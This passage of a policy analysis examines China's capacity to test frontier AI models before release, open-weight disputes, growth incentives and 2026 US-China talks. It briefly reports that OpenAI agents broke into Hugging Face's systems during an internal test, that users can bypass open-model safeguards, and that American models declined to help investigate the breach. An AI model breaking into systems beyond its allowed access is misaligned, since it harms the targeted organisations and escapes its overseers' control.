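The Shanghai AI Laboratory may be the country's most capable evaluator. It trains large models, so its researchers understand details that outsiders rarely see, such as how safety training changes a model's other abilities. It also runs OpenCompass, a platform with hundreds of tests. But Paul Triolo, writing for Asia Society, finds little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to other companies' models before release, or that its results automatically affect regulatory approval. It would also be judging competitors to its own models.

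This conflict of interest goes beyond one laboratory. A contributor to ChinaTalk worries that everyone with enough technical knowledge to brief the government also has a stake in the AI industry. A rival company's expert might exaggerate a danger, while the developer's own expert might play it down.

Chinese developers add that American chip restrictions leave them with too little computing power for safety testing. Several told Asia Society that companies short of resources are more likely to cut corners. They have an interest in saying this, since they also want the chips to train stronger models. But testing an agent over many long tasks does use a lot of computing power, and a state-run evaluator would face the same shortage.

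The lack of expertise therefore looks like a problem the state could solve within a few years if it made this a priority. It could give an existing institute the right to test unreleased models and enough chips to do so. It would also have to keep that institute independent of the companies, which may be harder when the ministries that regulate the industry also promote it.

### Internal use and the limits of a release gate

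Hogue-Spears acknowledges that the Interim Measures do not cover research and internal tools. This exclusion matters fairly little for misuse by the public, because outsiders cannot normally use a model that its developer keeps in-house, but it matters a great deal for loss of control. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so during an internal test, so a check before public release would have come too late.

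A developer could also use an unreleased model to help train the next one. If the most dangerous systems are those that speed up AI research, companies may keep them internal for commercial reasons, and the filing system would not cover them.

### The dispute over open weights

Open-weight models are the hardest case for a release gate, as Hogue-Spears also concedes, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 repeats TC260's warning that users can get around the safeguards, and adds that they can do so no matter how well the model resists jailbreaks in a test.

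One argument for open models is that they help safety, because outside researchers can study them and defenders can use them without a foreign company's permission. Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach by OpenAI's agents after American models declined to help. But attackers could benefit from the same freedom, and they may need to find only one weakness, while defenders have to repair all of them.

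Openness also has large economic benefits. Webster explains that it has brought Chinese start-ups attention, investment and talent, and has put Chinese technology into products around the world. It also lets Chinese companies rely on other people's computers for work they lack the chips to do. At home, cheap open models help factories, logistics networks and robotics companies adopt AI, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026).

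Webster gives several reasons why officials might consider the risk of open releases acceptable. China was already vulnerable to cyberattacks from sophisticated adversaries, and an attacker needs skill and computing power as well as a good model. The government is probably confident that its surveillance would catch dissidents who tried to use AI to organise. If concern about biological misuse became more pressing, officials could require developers to remove dangerous information from training data instead of banning open release.

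He also suggests that officials may be relying on China being slightly behind the leaders. If American companies meet a new danger first, Beijing would have some time to stop a similar Chinese release. Lawfare likewise cites the US–UK evaluation as placing Kimi K3 about six months behind the American frontier. But six months is a short time to write a test and train people to run it. The strategy would also fail if American companies kept the danger secret, or if a Chinese model developed an unusual ability first. Z.ai's benchmark result for GLM-5.3 suggests that the gap may already be smaller in cybersecurity than elsewhere.

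ChinaTalk's contributors disagreed in July about what Beijing would do with a model as capable as Mythos. Three thought staged access, starting with ministries and trusted companies, was the most likely outcome or tied for it. They put its probability at 45 to 65 percent, and that of a largely unrestricted release at 20 to 45 percent. A fourth thought the state would most likely keep the model secret. One argument for tighter control was that the benefits of openness are spread widely, while the harms would fall on a security establishment that does not want everyone to have hacking tools.

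Events since then fit none of these predictions exactly. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro were both released to the public with precautions that their developers announced. There is no public evidence of a programme that gave ministries access first, though a secret one would leave none. Still, it seems unlikely that officials would have let the weights out if they had regarded these models as extremely dangerous. They either accepted the risk or did not know enough to object.

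### Growth policy and tolerance for mistakes

Beijing will accept economic costs for some purposes. In April 2026 the state planner ordered Meta to unwind its roughly $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, showing that officials will break up a completed deal when they think national security requires it. But the order also helped China's AI industry by keeping technology and talent from an American company. A safety rule that delayed a Chinese flagship model would put protecting security in conflict with helping the industry.

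Regional leaders also have incentives to favour growth. According to Asia Society, they are assessed on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. A provincial official who delays a local company's model risks harming jobs, growth and innovation to prevent a danger that may never materialise. The state now owns part of DeepSeek, which gives it more influence over the company but also a financial interest in its success.

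The courts have been lenient towards developers too. In March 2026, the Supreme People's Court praised judges for respecting the "margin for error" in innovation, citing an unnamed case about a mistake by a generative AI service. According to Dang, the judges found no infringement because the developer had exercised due diligence and caused no actual harm. This closely matches the Hangzhou ruling on the invented campus. In the same report, the Supreme People's Court promised firm action against people who use AI to violate others' rights.

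We can infer fairly little about severe risks from the statement, because giving a wrong answer about a college is very different from helping with a cyberattack. But it does show that a senior institution sees tolerance for developers' mistakes as an achievement to report to the legislature. Regulators with the same attitude would probably want strong evidence of danger before they stopped a release.

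Many Chinese experts also see little need for more rules. A participant in unofficial US–China meetings writes in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* that Chinese policymakers and companies concentrate on existing issues, such as chip restrictions, filing and content compliance. Many experts think China already has a fairly comprehensive governance structure. That belief could delay new safety tests even if nobody opposed them on economic grounds.

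Thorbecke makes the best case for expecting more, arguing that the Party cares intensely about control and so has little reason to tolerate autonomous systems that could threaten its position. This is plausible, and it would give officials a reason to act even if they don't share Western worries about AI safety. But they would have to believe that the threat was close, and so far they have let developers publish the weights of increasingly capable models. The evidence suggests that Beijing will make sacrifices for political control and to keep technology in China, but there is no public case yet of it delaying a leading Chinese model because the model might cause a catastrophe.

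### The autumn talks with the United States

An agreement with Washington could make restraint easier for Chinese officials, who would worry less that safety rules were helping American competitors. The autumn summits produced little agreement of this kind. The September meeting between Xi and President Trump in Washington brought no major breakthroughs beyond the channel for reporting AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though analysts thought the new working groups could help prevent disputes from escalating.

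Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews reported the meeting under the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human was involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's official account had one line on AI, about preventing security risks and keeping the technology under human control. Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

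None of these announcements commits either country to test civilian models before release. Bessent also said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead, which gives Beijing little reason to expect anything in return for restraint. Contributors to Lawfare see more room for agreement on open-weight models, because they suspect neither government wants everyone to have a powerful hacking tool. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
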